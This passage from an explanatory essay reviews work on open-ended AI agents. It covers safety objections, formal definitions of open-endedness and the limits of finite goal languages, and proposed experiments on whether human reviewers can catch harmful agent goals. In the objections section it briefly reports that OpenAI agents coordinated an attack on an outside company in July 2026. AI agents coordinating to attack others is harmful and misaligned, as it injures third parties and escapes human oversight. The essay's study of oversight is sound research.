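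People could also decide which artifacts the system is allowed to build on, for example by deleting "waste food" from LMA3's memory.

### Their replies to objections

Sheth and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that groups of agents may learn to cooperate and regulate themselves without outside rules. They reply that coordination is not evidence of safety, and that agents that cooperate in a controlled experiment may behave differently when they run for longer with fewer limits. The OpenAI agents that coordinated an attack on an outside company in July 2026 are an example of coordination making things worse.

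The second argument is that open-ended methods can make AI more robust, for instance by generating varied attacks to train a model against. They agree that this is a real benefit but reply that the same methods can produce failures that are harder to predict. Their reply seems right, although it doesn't settle whether the benefit outweighs the harm.

The third objection is that nobody can effectively constrain open-ended systems, and that trying would slow down valuable research. The paper replies that it does not seek to restrict development broadly, and that early safety work could prevent a harsher reaction later. That answers the worry about slowing research but not the one about effectiveness. If limits on open-ended systems don't work, early safety work won't make deployment safe.

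The two papers don't address the objection that a designer could avoid much of the risk by fixing the goal language and varying the worlds. XLand's agents gained broad skills this way.

### Can a finite goal language be open-ended?

This compromise would not satisfy the case for capability if a finite goal language ruled out open-endedness by definition. Whether a finite goal language does so depends on what we count as the artifacts.

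Suppose first that the artifacts are the goals, and that the agent sets them in a fixed order. We freeze the observer's knowledge at time *t* and assume that the observer then gives each goal *g* a fixed probability p(g), regardless of when it appears. A common measure of error is −log₂ p(g), which is larger for less likely goals. With 24 goals, this error can take at most 24 values. At some point the agent sets a goal whose error is at least as large as that of every later goal. Nothing after it can be more surprising, so novelty ends. The same proof works for 256 goals or 10¹⁸.

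The proof depends on the probabilities being fixed. An observer who expected a goal to become less likely every day would be more surprised each time it appeared, but that would be due more to the observer's bad forecast than to the agent.

If the agent draws its goals at random, novelty can last forever. Suppose that it has only two goals, "open the jar" and "heat the pot", and that the probability of heating the pot in episode *T* is 0.5 − 0.4/T. The observer always knows the current probability and expects it to stay the same. Someone who stopped learning after the first episode would believe that the probability is 10%, and would make these errors on average:

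| Episode | Probability of "heat the pot" | Average error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 46% | 1.61 |
| 100 | 49.6% | 1.72 |
| Limit | 50% | 1.74 |

The error rises in every episode and never reaches its ceiling, so the agent meets the novelty condition. It also meets the learnability condition, because an observer who has watched for longer estimates the later probabilities better. Someone who stopped learning after ten episodes would have an average error of 1.00 at episode 100. So an agent that can only open a jar or heat a pot meets the formal definition of open-endedness.

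The definition needs a small change to exclude this agent, which nobody would call creative. If each rise in error had to be at least 0.1 bits, the agent in the table could produce at most six more rises after episode 2. Hughes and colleagues expect researchers to find several useful variants of their definition.

An older definition, from Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, has no such loophole. They call a process open-ended if it never stops producing things that the observer considers new. Such a process must produce infinitely many distinct things, so a finite set of goals cannot qualify, even in random order. They concede that real agents have finite lives and that a large finite set might be enough in practice. An infinite set can also be trivial, as when an agent's goals are to count to 1, then to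 2, and so on.

The finite argument also applies to free text of limited length, though such text allows far more goals than any agent could use up. Hughes and colleagues also argue that a language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for an observer who has modelled that dataset, although they allow that new context might change this. The agent that kept writing leap-year checkers and password generators shows how soon a free-text generator can become predictable.

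The argument from finiteness fails when the artifacts are behaviours or worlds, because an agent can pursue one goal in endlessly many ways and places. AlphaGo's artifacts were its successive strategies, and AdA's were successive versions of the agent. AdA's novelty levelled off because of its tasks and its network, and Hughes and colleagues do not mention its goal language as a cause. Simulators and networks also have limits, but a designer can enlarge them without adding words to the goal language.

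In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) argue that novelty and learnability are the wrong test of open-endedness, because an agent can keep producing new and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They study bandits, simple problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. They measure the least information about the environment that an agent needs to earn a given average reward, and call a problem open-ended if some agent can keep increasing this amount at a steady rate.

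With a finite set of actions, the amount of information can never exceed the logarithm of the number of actions, because that much is enough to specify any one of them. If we treat choosing a goal as the action, the limit is 8 bits for IMAGINE's 256 goals and about 60 bits for XLand's 10¹⁸. Even with infinitely many actions, the amount grows only logarithmically if trying one action reveals nothing about the rest. A free-text agent therefore needs goals that build on one another, not just a long list of them. Zhu and Van Roy prove these results only for bandits, which have no sequences of actions to learn, so the limits do not apply to everything an agent might learn while pursuing its goals.

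### What each side would have to measure

To persuade Sheth and colleagues, advocates of open-endedness would need to show that people can still anticipate what the agents will do. Hughes and colleagues suggest measuring open-endedness by how well people predict a system's artifacts. In a safety version of that measure, reviewers would see the first part of a run and try to identify harmful goals in the next part before the agent pursued them. If their recall stayed high as the goals became stranger, novelty would look much less dangerous. The advocates would also need to show that free-text goals beat a fixed grammar in a like-for-like test, because otherwise there's little reason to accept the extra risk.

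To support their claim that the conflict in their triangle is structural, Sheth and colleagues would need to measure it. They could vary how fast an agent proposes goals and how new the goals are, and count the unacceptable ones that get past review. They should then repeat the test with more reviewers. If the extra reviewers removed the increase in unacceptable goals, the conflict would be a matter of money. If unacceptable goals still got past review more often when they were novel, however long the reviewers spent on each, the claim would be much more convincing.

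Ecoffet and colleagues proposed two experiments in 2020 that would help settle the matter. In one, an algorithm has to find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. If it found nearly as many as an unrestricted search, creativity would require giving up less control than Sheth and colleagues fear. In the other, researchers copy a run partway through and continue the copies with different random seeds. If the copies soon pursued very different goals, a reviewer who had approved one would know little about the others.
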